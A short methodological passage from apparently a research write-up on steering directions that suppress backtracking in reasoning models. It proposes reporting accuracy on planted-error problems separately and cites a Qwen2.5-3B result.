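Accuracy is more informative on problems with a planted error, provided that the error leads to a wrong final answer unless the model fixes it. When Chang and colleagues appended "Answer" to a flawed solution, which left little room for revision, Qwen2.5-3B got only 3.7% of the problems right. Backtracking is rarely redundant here, so a direction that suppresses it should noticeably lower accuracy. Researchers should report accuracy on these problems separately from accuracy on ordinary ones. If suppression lowers accuracy on the planted-error problems with the cue words banned, and random directions don't, then the direction affects correction itself, even if accuracy on ordinary problems doesn't change.
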